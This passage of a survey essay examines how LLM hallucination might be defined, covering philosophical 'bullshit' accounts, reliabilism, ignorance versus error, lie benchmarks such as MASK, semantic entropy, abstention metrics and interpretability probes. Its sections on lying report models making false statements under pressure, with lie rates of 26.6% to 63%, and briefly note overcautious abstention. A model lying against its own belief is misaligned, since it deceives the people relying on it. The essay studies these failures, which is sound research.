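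The claim that all of a model's output is indifferent to truth fails as a definition of hallucination because it doesn't distinguish invented articles from real ones. It may still be useful as a warning to the public not to trust fluent text.

### A process account without a mind

Some of these objections apply only to the process account that Hicks and colleagues defend. Fisher (2024) proposes a different one in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She argues that if language models have no minds, they aren't speakers, any more than the wind says "shhh" when it blows through trees, and so they can't be indifferent to what they say. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes, as responding to a request for facts with a claim that the system has not assessed for truth or falsity.

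On this definition, a model that answers by unconstrained prediction of the next word is bullshitting even if it correctly names Paris as the capital of France. A system that first checks its draft against an outside source is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer is false. Fisher also considers a system that checks its drafts and releases only the false ones, which might be doing something like lying but wouldn't be bullshitting.

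One can often apply this process-based definition without examining a model's internal states. If the check is a separate step, such as a search, an engineer can tell from the system's design or logs whether it took place. The definition is harder to apply to a model that works alone. Fisher writes that, as far as we know, such models assess which words are likely, not which claims are true. But if some of the computation inside a network amounted to assessing truth, the model could meet her standard without consulting anything, and only examining its internals would establish that.

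Her own experience shows how little one can infer about this from replies. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe when the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but the reply placed it in the summer of 1992 and described him emerging soaked and smiling. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of it. The system seemed to her to have begun checking its answers. She then learned that other users were still getting false stories, so the two replies may have differed for some other reason, such as the random choice of tokens.

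### Empty contributions to an inquiry

Wyatt notes that Gunkel and Coghlan don't develop a detailed output-based account, and he looks for one in Florian Cova (2024). In Cova's main example, a tourist in Nice asks about a dish on a menu. The waiter tells him it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the tourist is disappointed when sardines in oil arrive. An experienced diner could work out roughly what the name refers to, so it isn't random, but Cova still considers it bullshit because it seems to offer much more than it does.

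He generalizes this by defining an assertion as bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry but would seem much less interesting to a minimally competent person who inspected it closely. Such a person understands the terms, recognizes obvious fallacies, knows what most people know and looks up whatever is easy to find. The five invented articles clearly qualify, since a quick search exposes them. A false birthday for someone who left no accessible records might not, because nobody could easily discover the error. Whether an invented fact is bullshit would then depend on how good the public records are.

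Wyatt's simpler definition is that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. An assertion is more likely to be bullshit if it is false, trivial, vague, irrelevant or fabricated, because each of these can stop it from furthering those aims. The invented articles are bullshit by this definition because they don't help anyone who wants to read about theories of truth, but the review isn't, because it helps the author of the draft.

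The three accounts disagree even about simple replies:

| Reply | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of nonexistent articles, which the system didn't check | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| "The capital of France is Paris", which the system didn't check | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A wrong date, which the system took from an unreliable website it consulted | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |

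Wyatt's column is the closest to the ordinary use of "hallucination", but his definition applies to different cases. If someone asks who won the Nobel Prize and a model replies that it was a writer, the reply is true but useless, so it is bullshit by his definition but not a hallucination. A careful scientist's honest mistake may also do nothing for an inquiry, and it seems harsh to call that bullshit. Even the menu is a doubtful case, since a tourist who reads "Prince of the Seas" can expect something from the sea, which is some help in choosing a meal. Cova's version handles this better because it requires only that an assertion deliver much less than it promised.

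### A model that fabricates 40% of the time

An output-based account of bullshit must still explain the activity of bullshitting. Cova's definition requires the bullshitter to care about the impression it makes and to be aware that it lacks good reasons. Wyatt considers this too contentious to apply to language models. He proposes that an entity is bullshitting when it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On this definition, a model can be bullshitting even when it happens to produce something useful, and it can occasionally produce bullshit without bullshitting.

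Suppose that a model answers 1,000 factual questions and fabricates 400 of the answers, and that the other 600 are correct and useful. Since 40% is less than half, the model isn't bullshitting, even while it writes one of the fabrications. That is already surprising for a system that invents two answers in every five. The result also depends on how one describes the process. Suppose that half of the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones:

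| Process | Answers | Fabricated | Share | Bullshitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | No |
| Answering questions about famous people | 500 | 20 | 4% | No |
| Answering questions about obscure people | 500 | 380 | 76% | Yes |

When the model invents a birthday for an obscure person, it is running both the process in the first row and the one in the third. It is therefore both bullshitting and not bullshitting, unless something determines which description is right. Wyatt's definition can't determine this because it supplies only a rate, and one can calculate a rate for any group of answers. It classifies a process as bullshitting by its outputs alone, so two models with entirely different internal workings get the same verdict if their rates match.

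Wyatt's own examples avoid this by describing processes, such as speculating about issues of which one has little or no knowledge, or writing an insincere statement for a job application. Knowledge and sincerity are facts about the speaker, and we need them to decide which outputs to group together. So although he presents the definition as output-based, applying it seems to require some information about the process.

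### The comparison with reliabilism

This definition closely resembles reliabilism, a theory of justified belief in epistemology. Alvin Goldman's 1979 essay *What Is Justified Belief?* defends the theory, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the time from a good clock has a justified belief, and someone who picks a time at random doesn't, even if both are right. The person doesn't have to care about truth, so by this standard the quiz contestant who only wants money does as well as a devoted scholar.

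Reliabilism faces the same difficulty in describing the process, which philosophers call the generality problem. A person who recognizes a friend across a dark street is using eyesight, which is reliable, and also eyesight at a distance in the dark, which is much less reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose between such descriptions. One common response is to choose the description that matches the psychological process at work, which requires knowing something about what goes on in the person's head.

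The corresponding response for the model in the table would be to find out whether it uses different processes for famous and obscure people. If it retrieves stored birthdays for the famous ones and generates plausible dates for the rest, the last two rows are the right ones to use. If it uses the same process for both and just succeeds more often with famous people, there is a better case for using the overall figure of 40%. We can't tell which is true by counting correct answers.

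Reliabilism also separates whether a belief is true from whether a reliable method produced it, two questions that the bullshit dispute tends to merge. If a model names Jon Fosse by a lucky guess, its answer is true but its method is unreliable. A model that usually reports prizes correctly can still make a rare mistake, giving a false answer by a reliable method. We can make both judgments about each model without deciding whether "hallucination" should refer to falsity or unreliability, and without attributing indifference to either model.

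### What would decide the matter

Hicks and colleagues infer that the models are indifferent to truth from what developers trained them to do. But training a network to predict or imitate text could make it responsive to truth, if that helps with the task. Whether it has done so is partly a question about the network's internal processes.

A process that responds to truth must do more than produce true sentences. For example, it should lead to a correct answer even when the most common phrasing in the training data conflicts with the evidence there. A model that only followed common phrasing would repeat the folk belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. A correct reply wouldn't prove that a model responds to truth, because a developer may have corrected that particular misconception. It would be stronger evidence if a model that had learned to avoid some errors, or to abstain when it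 lacked information, did the same on unfamiliar topics. Replies can provide some evidence of this, and experiments on models' internal processes look for the mechanism directly.

If such a process exists and influences what the model writes, then it is wrong to claim that nothing in the production of its answers aims at truth. At best, the claim is about motives, and by that standard the quiz contestant would also be a bullshitter. A definition of hallucination could then refer to process without counting every answer as a hallucination. For instance, it could cover only output that the model produces when this process fails or something else overrides it.

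If no such process exists, the critics are right that true and false answers come about in the same way. But then nothing about how the citations were produced could distinguish the invented ones from the real ones, and anyone who wanted a term for the invented ones would have to define it by comparing the output with a reference.

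## Definitions that turn on what the model knows or believes

Three pupils write that 7 × 8 = 54. The first never learned the seven times table, the second knows it but slipped, and the third knows it but answered wrongly to annoy the teacher. The answers are equally wrong, but a teacher would treat them differently and probably call the first ignorance, the second a mistake, and the third something close to a lie.

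Some researchers want the same distinctions for language models. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature may have lacked the right answer, may have had it and made a mistake, or may have had it and given another answer anyway. To tell these cases apart, we need evidence beyond the answer itself. We can ask the model again under other conditions or examine its activations, but the two methods don't always agree.

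### Ignorance and error

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model lacks the information for a correct answer. In the other, it answers wrongly even though it gives the right answer when the prompt is slightly different.

Simhi and colleagues sort the cases by asking the model each question six times in a plain format, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies contain it, and as ignorant if none do. They set aside everything in between.

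They then took the questions a model knew and asked them again in four altered prompts:

- an instruction to give entirely factual and precise answers
- a request for help in the voice of an invented character
- a story, with typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test
- three other questions, each with a wrong answer already filled in

Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, tested on two sets of trivia questions, gave false answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions whose answers they knew. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual led to errors on 4% to 12% of these questions. In one case, that instruction changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

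The practical argument for the distinction is that the two kinds respond to different remedies. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the hallucinations from ignorance. Some of this gap is expected, because they had selected the first group for questions that a plain prompt always answered correctly and the second for questions that it never did. Still, a developer would want to know which group a false answer belongs to before paying for a search tool.

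The classification also depends on the model. Simhi and colleagues compared two models on questions whose answers both knew. Among the questions that at least one model answered wrongly, both did so on only 10% to 36%.

Simhi and colleagues describe ignorance as the absence of the answer from the model's weights, but they test for it using only the model's replies. Six replies to the unaltered prompt showed whether the model knew the answer, and its reply to an altered prompt showed whether it then erred. The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's activations, which distinguished ignorance, error and correct answers moderately well, but its training labels came from those same replies.

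### Answers that are readable but not given

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the missing answer inside the network. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. The "logit lens" applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens would score well if the computation stopped there.

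They tested eight models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 500 questions per model. For each question a model got wrong, they compared the first token of the right answer with the first tokens of up to eight decoys. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces. They counted the right answer as readable if its best score in the middle layers was higher than every decoy's best score. They also tried two other ways of reading the activations and ran a control with a classifier trained on random labels.

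| Method of reading | Wrong answers with the right one readable, across eight models | Llama-3.1-8B, out of 358 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% | 129 |
| Logit lens with a correction for each layer | 33–43% | 152 |
| Trained classifier | 27–31% | 108 |
| All three of these methods | 10–16% | 48 |
| Classifier trained on random labels (control) | 10–15% | 45 |

The trained classifier clearly beat the control, so some information about the right answer is present in a fair number of failures. If "the model had the answer" means that the answer was readable, Llama-3.1-8B had it in 48 or 152 cases, depending on the method. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that readability is always relative to a particular reader, and they warn against interpreting it as a belief.

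They also tested whether changing the model's final activations could produce the right answer. A token's score depends on how far these activations point in that token's direction. When the researchers raised this quantity for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes, the right first token ranked highest in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size almost never had this effect. This does not show that the models knew the answers all along, because the edit uses the right answer and so partly supplies what was missing. The edit worked no better when the answer had been readable, and in matched comparisons it worked somewhat worse. The full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases, because a right first token can still lead to a wrong name.

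Another experiment comes closer to separating ignorance from error. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one at a point about three-quarters of the way through the network. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the activations came from a different question. So the network had computed something specific to the fact in the successful format that it computed too weakly, or not at all, in the failing one.

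Looking inside a model is not necessarily more reliable than asking it questions. An earlier version of this work applied a normalization step twice at the last layer, which distorted many of the measurements. A later version corrected the error and withdrew the claim that models divide into two groups according to why they fail.

### Lying needs a belief to contradict

The third pupil's case is harder to define. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual philosophical view that a liar asserts something they don't believe. Falsehood alone isn't enough, because jokes, fiction and honest mistakes also contain false sentences. On this view, if a model has no beliefs, it can say false things but can't lie.

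In an early definition for language models, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (*How to Catch an AI Liar*, 2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right one under ordinary prompts. They wanted to separate lies from hallucinations, which they described as often being "honest mistakes", though they allowed that lies could also be treated as a subclass of hallucinations. But Llama's Arctic fox answer also meets this definition. Llama answered a plain question correctly and then got it wrong after an instruction to be factual, and it would be odd to call that a lie. Checking that the model can give the right answer rules out ignorance, but it doesn't distinguish a lie from an error.

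Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add the other ingredients. They define lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, with the intent that someone accept S as true. Honesty depends on whether S matches B, and accuracy on whether B matches the facts. Applied to the Nobel question, this gives:

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Lie? |
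|---|---|---|---|
| Fosse | Fosse | Yes | No |
| Fosse | Murakami | Yes | Yes |
| Murakami | Murakami | No | No |
| Murakami | Fosse | No | Yes |
| Varies from one attempt to the next | Murakami | No belief | No |

The fourth model is lying even though what it says is true. The last model has no settled belief about the winner, so it is neither lying nor sincerely reporting a false belief. Many typical hallucinations are like this, such as when a model gives a random birthday for someone whose birthday it never learned. A definition of hallucination as the honest expression of a false belief would exclude them.

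MASK has 1,500 examples, each with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, the prompt may have it write a press statement for a company with something to hide. To find the model's belief, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no matters, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief and can't be scored as lying. A second language model extracts the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions.

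Ten leading models of the time had lie rates ranging from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that only counts false statements would mix these two trends.

Ren and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human labels on a sample of 150, and the two agreed in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier answer had been truthful, and its replies matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. These results are some evidence that the test picks out a real pattern, but weaker evidence of intent, which they built into the scenarios and didn't test separately. A model that writes false text for a fictional press officer might be trying to mislead the public, or it might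 be completing the kind of document the prompt asks for. Answers to the neutral questions can't distinguish these cases, since the model would have the right answer available in both.

### Ten answers sorted by meaning

MASK refers to a model's beliefs without examining its internal states. This suggests a middle position between judging a single output and examining internal states, in which a definition treats knowledge, belief or confidence as a pattern in the outputs the model would produce.

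The best-known example concerns confidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues single out "confabulations", answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. They measure arbitrariness by sampling several replies to the same question and checking how much the replies vary in meaning.

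Suppose we ask the Nobel question ten times and receive ten differently worded sentences. Five name Murakami, three name Fosse and two name Annie Ernaux. Counting each wording as a separate answer would suggest that the model is completely undecided. So a second program first compares the replies in pairs and groups two together if each follows from the other, the same two-way test that van Deemter applies to a text and its input. This leaves three groups, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Semantic entropy measures how spread out they are:

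H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of replies in group c. Here H is about 1.49 bits, while ten separate groups would give 3.32. If all ten sentences named Murakami, H would be zero, however varied the wording. A fuller version of the method weights the groups by the probabilities of their replies, but the simple one needs nothing except the text.

A high value indicates that an answer is arbitrary, not that it is incorrect. The three replies that name Fosse come from the same scattered distribution as the other seven, yet they are right. So the definition of a confabulation still needs a reference answer, but the detector can work without one. That is its main advantage for questions whose answers nobody has checked.

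The method also misses anything a model gets wrong consistently. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement and said that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones. A model that learned of Murakami's supposed victory from a mistaken web page might name him ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a different problem that needs a different name. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post from their research group at Oxford, objects that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error, with no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all.

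The term "confabulation" is ambiguous because Kim and colleagues use it in almost the opposite sense from Farquhar. For them, a confident wrong answer is a confabulation only if no rewording of the question produces the right one. Ten replies that name Murakami would be confabulations under their definition but not under Farquhar's. The reverse would be true of the mixed set, in which Fosse appears three times.

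The mixed set shows that the model's answers are unstable, but does not by itself show that the model has no belief about the winner. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), which develops the method further, makes roughly that inference when it takes incompatible answers to indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". Whether the answers reflect any underlying state is a further question, and the measure works just as well without settling it.

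### Scoring the admission of ignorance

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, are more cautious about such claims. They call their Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) a fully behavioural, non-cognitive measure. It scores how a model responds to 3,000 questions that it shouldn't be able to answer. The questions are split evenly among four categories: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training data ends; true but very obscure facts; and documents from which the researchers removed the answer.

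A program labels each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong one. The score has three parts. For N replies:

EHQ₁ = (abstentions + hedged answers) / N

EHQ₂ = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers) / N

EHQ₃ = 1 − Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The last part measures calibration, and covers only the n unqualified answers. The researchers ask the model for its confidence in each answer and sort the answers into ten bands by the number it gives. They then compare the average stated confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right, weighting each band by its size, n_b / n. If a model claims 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap is 0.3 and EHQ₃ is 0.7. The overall score is

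EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

The weights express the authors' view that an unqualified falsehood does the most harm. Fourteen models entered the main analysis, with scores from 0.31 to 0.81:

| Model | Restraint (EHQ₁) | Avoiding falsehoods (EHQ₂) | Calibration (EHQ₃) | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
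| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer more often than any other model, but its stated confidence was a fairly poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything, and its stated confidence was a better guide to its accuracy than most models' was. A user might reasonably prefer either, depending on how harmful wrong answers are and how easy they are to check.

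The first two parts of the formula are largely redundant. They differ only by the share of unqualified correct answers, which is necessarily zero for invented things and missing passages, and their correlation across the models was 0.99.

Purely behavioural scoring also requires a lot of interpretation. Two people who labelled 560 of the replies agreed closely, but the program agreed with them much less, especially about hedging, and it understated the models' restraint by about 14 percentage points. The confidence numbers were also hard to interpret. Models were supposed to report a confidence of 0 if they hadn't given an answer, but the share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 7% to 80%. Some models apparently reported how sure they were about abstaining, so Şenol and colleagues excluded abstentions from EHQ₃. When they recalculated the scores from the human labels, the same four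 Claude models still ranked highest, so the broad ranking is probably more reliable than the exact values.

### Fewer wrong answers, higher rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a simpler behavioural figure and calls it the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* began as a set of 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer and didn't abstain:

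hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

It would be easy to read this as the share of answers that are false, but it isn't. Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 |
| Abstained | 80 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 120 / 200 = 60% | 180 / 600 = 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 120 / 920 = 13% | 180 / 580 = 31% |
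| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 68 | 22 |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers than Model B but has twice the hallucination rate, because the rate excludes the 800 questions that A got right and measures only how A handles the rest. A user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be false needs the 13% figure, though someone who asks mainly about things at the edge of the model's knowledge might care more about the 60%.

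The benchmark's main score, in the last row, does not penalize abstaining. When the benchmark first appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because it answered more questions correctly, while hallucination rates remained high. A later ranking from Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%. The three lowest hallucination rates were 1%, 12% and 13%. The lowest was for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on almost everything it couldn't answer, which would be most of the test for a model of that size.

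The choice of questions affects the main score and the hallucination rate differently. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' main scores fell. If we removed 300 questions that Model A got right, its main score would fall from 68 to 54, but its hallucination rate would still be 60%.

The data don't quite show that these wrong answers are guesses. A falsehood that a model learned in training and repeats every time raises the hallucination rate just as a wrong name picked at random does, while a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Semantic entropy would distinguish the repeated falsehood from the random name, which the hallucination rate was not designed to do.

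### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a pattern of behaviour can be enough for belief. Gilbert Ryle and, more recently, Eric Schwitzgebel have defended different forms of the dispositional account, on which believing that Jon Fosse won the prize consists largely in being disposed to act as though he did. A believer names him when asked, corrects someone who says Murakami, and draws the obvious conclusions. On representational accounts, a belief is an inner state that stands for something in the world and plays a certain part in producing behaviour, so the behaviour is only evidence of the belief.

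Research on hallucination often describes belief as something inside the model but tests for it using the model's answers. Ren and colleagues describe beliefs as a model's consistent internalization of facts, which sounds like a claim about internal representations, but then define a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. Simhi and colleagues likewise start with the model's parameters and then test its replies.

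Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a demanding version of the representational account, in which a belief is distinguished by being defective if it is false. Carrying information isn't enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Representing the world isn't enough either, since imagination does that too. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, unlike someone who only imagines it.

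Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text fails this condition. Its internal states are supposed to help predict the next token, and a false representation can serve that purpose well. Further training can change what the states are for. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth may become part of the standard for the states that produce them. However, they note that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

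This condition depends at least partly on something outside the model's internal state. Hofweber and colleagues say it matters whether developers chose the training text for its truth or the text merely happened to be true. So two models might be identical even though only one has beliefs, and a definition of hallucination based on this account would depend on training history, as the one in *HalluLens* does.

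Their way of measuring the strength of a belief is much closer to the behavioural measures. They ask the model whether some claim p is the case and compare the probabilities of agreement and disagreement:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model answers yes with probability 0.54 and no with probability 0.06, and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in yes is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. This calculation uses only the output distribution. Its proponents concede that it fails for a model that is able to lie, because such a model's answers may differ from what it believes.

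Lying is the hardest case for a dispositional account. Suppose two models name Murakami as the prize winner however we ask, but one never learned who won and the other did. If belief is just a disposition to answer questions, the two models have the same belief about the winner. A defender can reply that their other dispositions may differ. The model that learned the answer might use it when planning a trip to the laureate's home town, or behave oddly after giving the false one. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly found that after a model had lied, its yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions revealed the lie, even when some of the questions were nonsense. If the hidden knowledge never affected anything the model did, it is hard to see what calling it a belief would add.

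Most philosophers who look for beliefs inside models already require such an effect. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue, as Williams and colleagues report, that an inner state counts as a belief only if the system uses it, and that a state can be more or less belief-like. The answers that Ruscio and Thompson could read from the model's inner states may partly qualify. When they removed the direction that carried the right answer in a middle layer, that answer's final score fell relative to its rival's, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. They treat this result as provisional, but if it holds, the network was using some information about the right answer while producing the wrong one.

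The dispositional account seems mostly sufficient for sorting hallucinations. Whether a model lacks an answer, wavers or contradicts what it says elsewhere depends on what it would say in other circumstances. So a definition of hallucination can depend on belief in this sense without mentioning activations, although it can't be applied to one output alone. Activations would still be useful as evidence of what a model would say in untested circumstances.

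### What could the model have known?

A behavioural measure avoids activations, but it has to assume something about what was available to the model. Simhi and colleagues assume that six plain questions are enough to find out. If a model gives the right answer one time in ten, though, the chance that six independent samples all miss it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so more than half of such cases would count as complete ignorance. The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that says yes to every yes-or-no question would get six out of six on the half where yes is correct, without knowing anything about the subject. Simhi and colleagues avoid this by using questions with open answers.

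Asking neutral questions also assumes that we can recognise them. Ren and colleagues treat the reply without pressure as the belief and the reply under pressure as the possible lie. That is natural when the pressure is an instruction to protect a company's reputation, but less clearly right in the polar bear and Arctic fox example, where Llama gave the false answer when it was told to be factual.

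The EHQ assumes that the models can't answer its questions. That assumption is safe for questions about an invented person or a passage that the researchers removed. For obscure facts it is only an expectation, and the models gave unqualified correct answers to 23.6% of those questions, as well as to 4.8% of questions about events after their training data ended. Şenol and colleagues say that they set what counts as unknown by rule and don't observe it in the model.

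A model that declines to answer a question it could have answered may be overly cautious rather than honest. Şenol and colleagues tested for this by restoring the missing values to the altered documents. The models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and gave it correctly in 99.2% when it was present, so they weren't refusing everything. The study had no matching test for the other three categories.

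Artificial Analysis makes no assumption about which questions a model could have answered, so its hallucination rate can't distinguish caution from ignorance. Suppose Model A starts to abstain on 200 of the 800 questions it used to get right. Its users get 200 fewer correct answers and the same 120 wrong ones, but because it now abstains on 280 questions, its hallucination rate falls from 60% to 30%. Nobody could tell from the new counts alone that the model had those 200 answers. Finding out would require asking the questions again in other ways, checking the training data, or looking for the answers in the activations.

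## Whether hallucinations share an internal process

A process-based definition can pick out hallucinations only if models produce them differently from correct answers. When researchers looked inside models to test this, their first results suggested that a model carries a general signal of whether its answer is true. Later experiments have found that several processes can produce false answers, and at least one of them looks much like the process that produces true ones.

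### What probes can read

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model many questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the marks from the activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier of this kind on true and false statements in 2023. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes the work that followed, including Marks and Tegmark's report that a linear boundary separates true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Fosse" in "The winner was Jon Fosse". Accuracies of 80% to 90% were common. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on financial questions, treats it as established that researchers can read correctness from activations.

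But Orgad and colleagues also found that these signals carried over poorly from one set of questions to another, which would be surprising if they were a general mark of truth. A probe can also predict errors from the question alone. Models get most questions about recent events wrong, so a probe that responds to a recent date will seem to detect errors. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing probes with classifiers that were given only the question and its category. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, using the activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points on the main benchmark. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted errors on new material at least as well as probes did.

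Probes do better when the prompt contains what the model needs to judge a claim. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from the premises in the prompt. The model answered "YES" every time, so its correct and incorrect answers were the same word. A probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The relative probabilities of "YES" and "NO" scored 0.89 without any probe, so much of the information was also in the output distribution.

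In another task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a long series of moves. It couldn't keep track of the moves, and the probe scored only 0.58. The network's internal states seem to differ between true and false answers only when it has computed something that bears on the truth.

### A refusal circuit that misfires

A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not what the network does with it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps that determine whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They broke its activations into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name, and worked out which features strengthened or weakened which others.

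When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replies that it can't find a record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for familiar names and known answers inhibit this group, so Jordan's name turns the refusal off. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess.

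The same circuit may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the model's refusal. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made the model refuse.

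This circuit is probably the best candidate so far for a process behind hallucination, because changing it changed what the model wrote. The account is incomplete, though. The researchers had to make changes that were large compared with the natural activations, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit also doesn't cover all of the model's hallucinations. When Haiku had to continue the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The default refusal depends on the conversation format, so there was presumably no refusal to suppress.

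The circuit also does not distinguish false answers from true ones. It correctly suppresses refusal for questions about Michael Jordan too. If Haiku had happened to guess a paper that Karpathy did write, the familiar name would have suppressed refusal in the same way, and the answer would have been true. The circuit helps explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but whether the answer is false depends on the guess.

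Other models may not have this default. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B normally attempts an answer and refuses only some questions about events after its training data ends. One feature produced the opening words of refusals, but a search through 32,768 features found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The strongest candidates responded to topics and phrasing. The search could have missed a feature for wrong answers, because it covered one set of features at one layer, and that set captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

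Kazei also pushed the activations away from refusal. The model then gave wrong answers to 77% of 30 questions it had previously refused, while 93% of 30 correct answers stayed correct. The same internal change therefore had different results depending on whether the model had the fact.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for hallucination in single neurons, the small units whose activations make up part of each layer. They trained a classifier on answers to trivia questions, using a method that ignores all but the most useful neurons. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. In six models, these "H-Neurons" nearly always predicted hallucination better than the same number of random neurons:

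| Model and neurons used | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, H-Neurons | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, random neurons | 68.4% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, H-Neurons | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random neurons | 56.1% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The exception is in the third row, where the smaller Llama's H-Neurons did worse than random ones on invented things.

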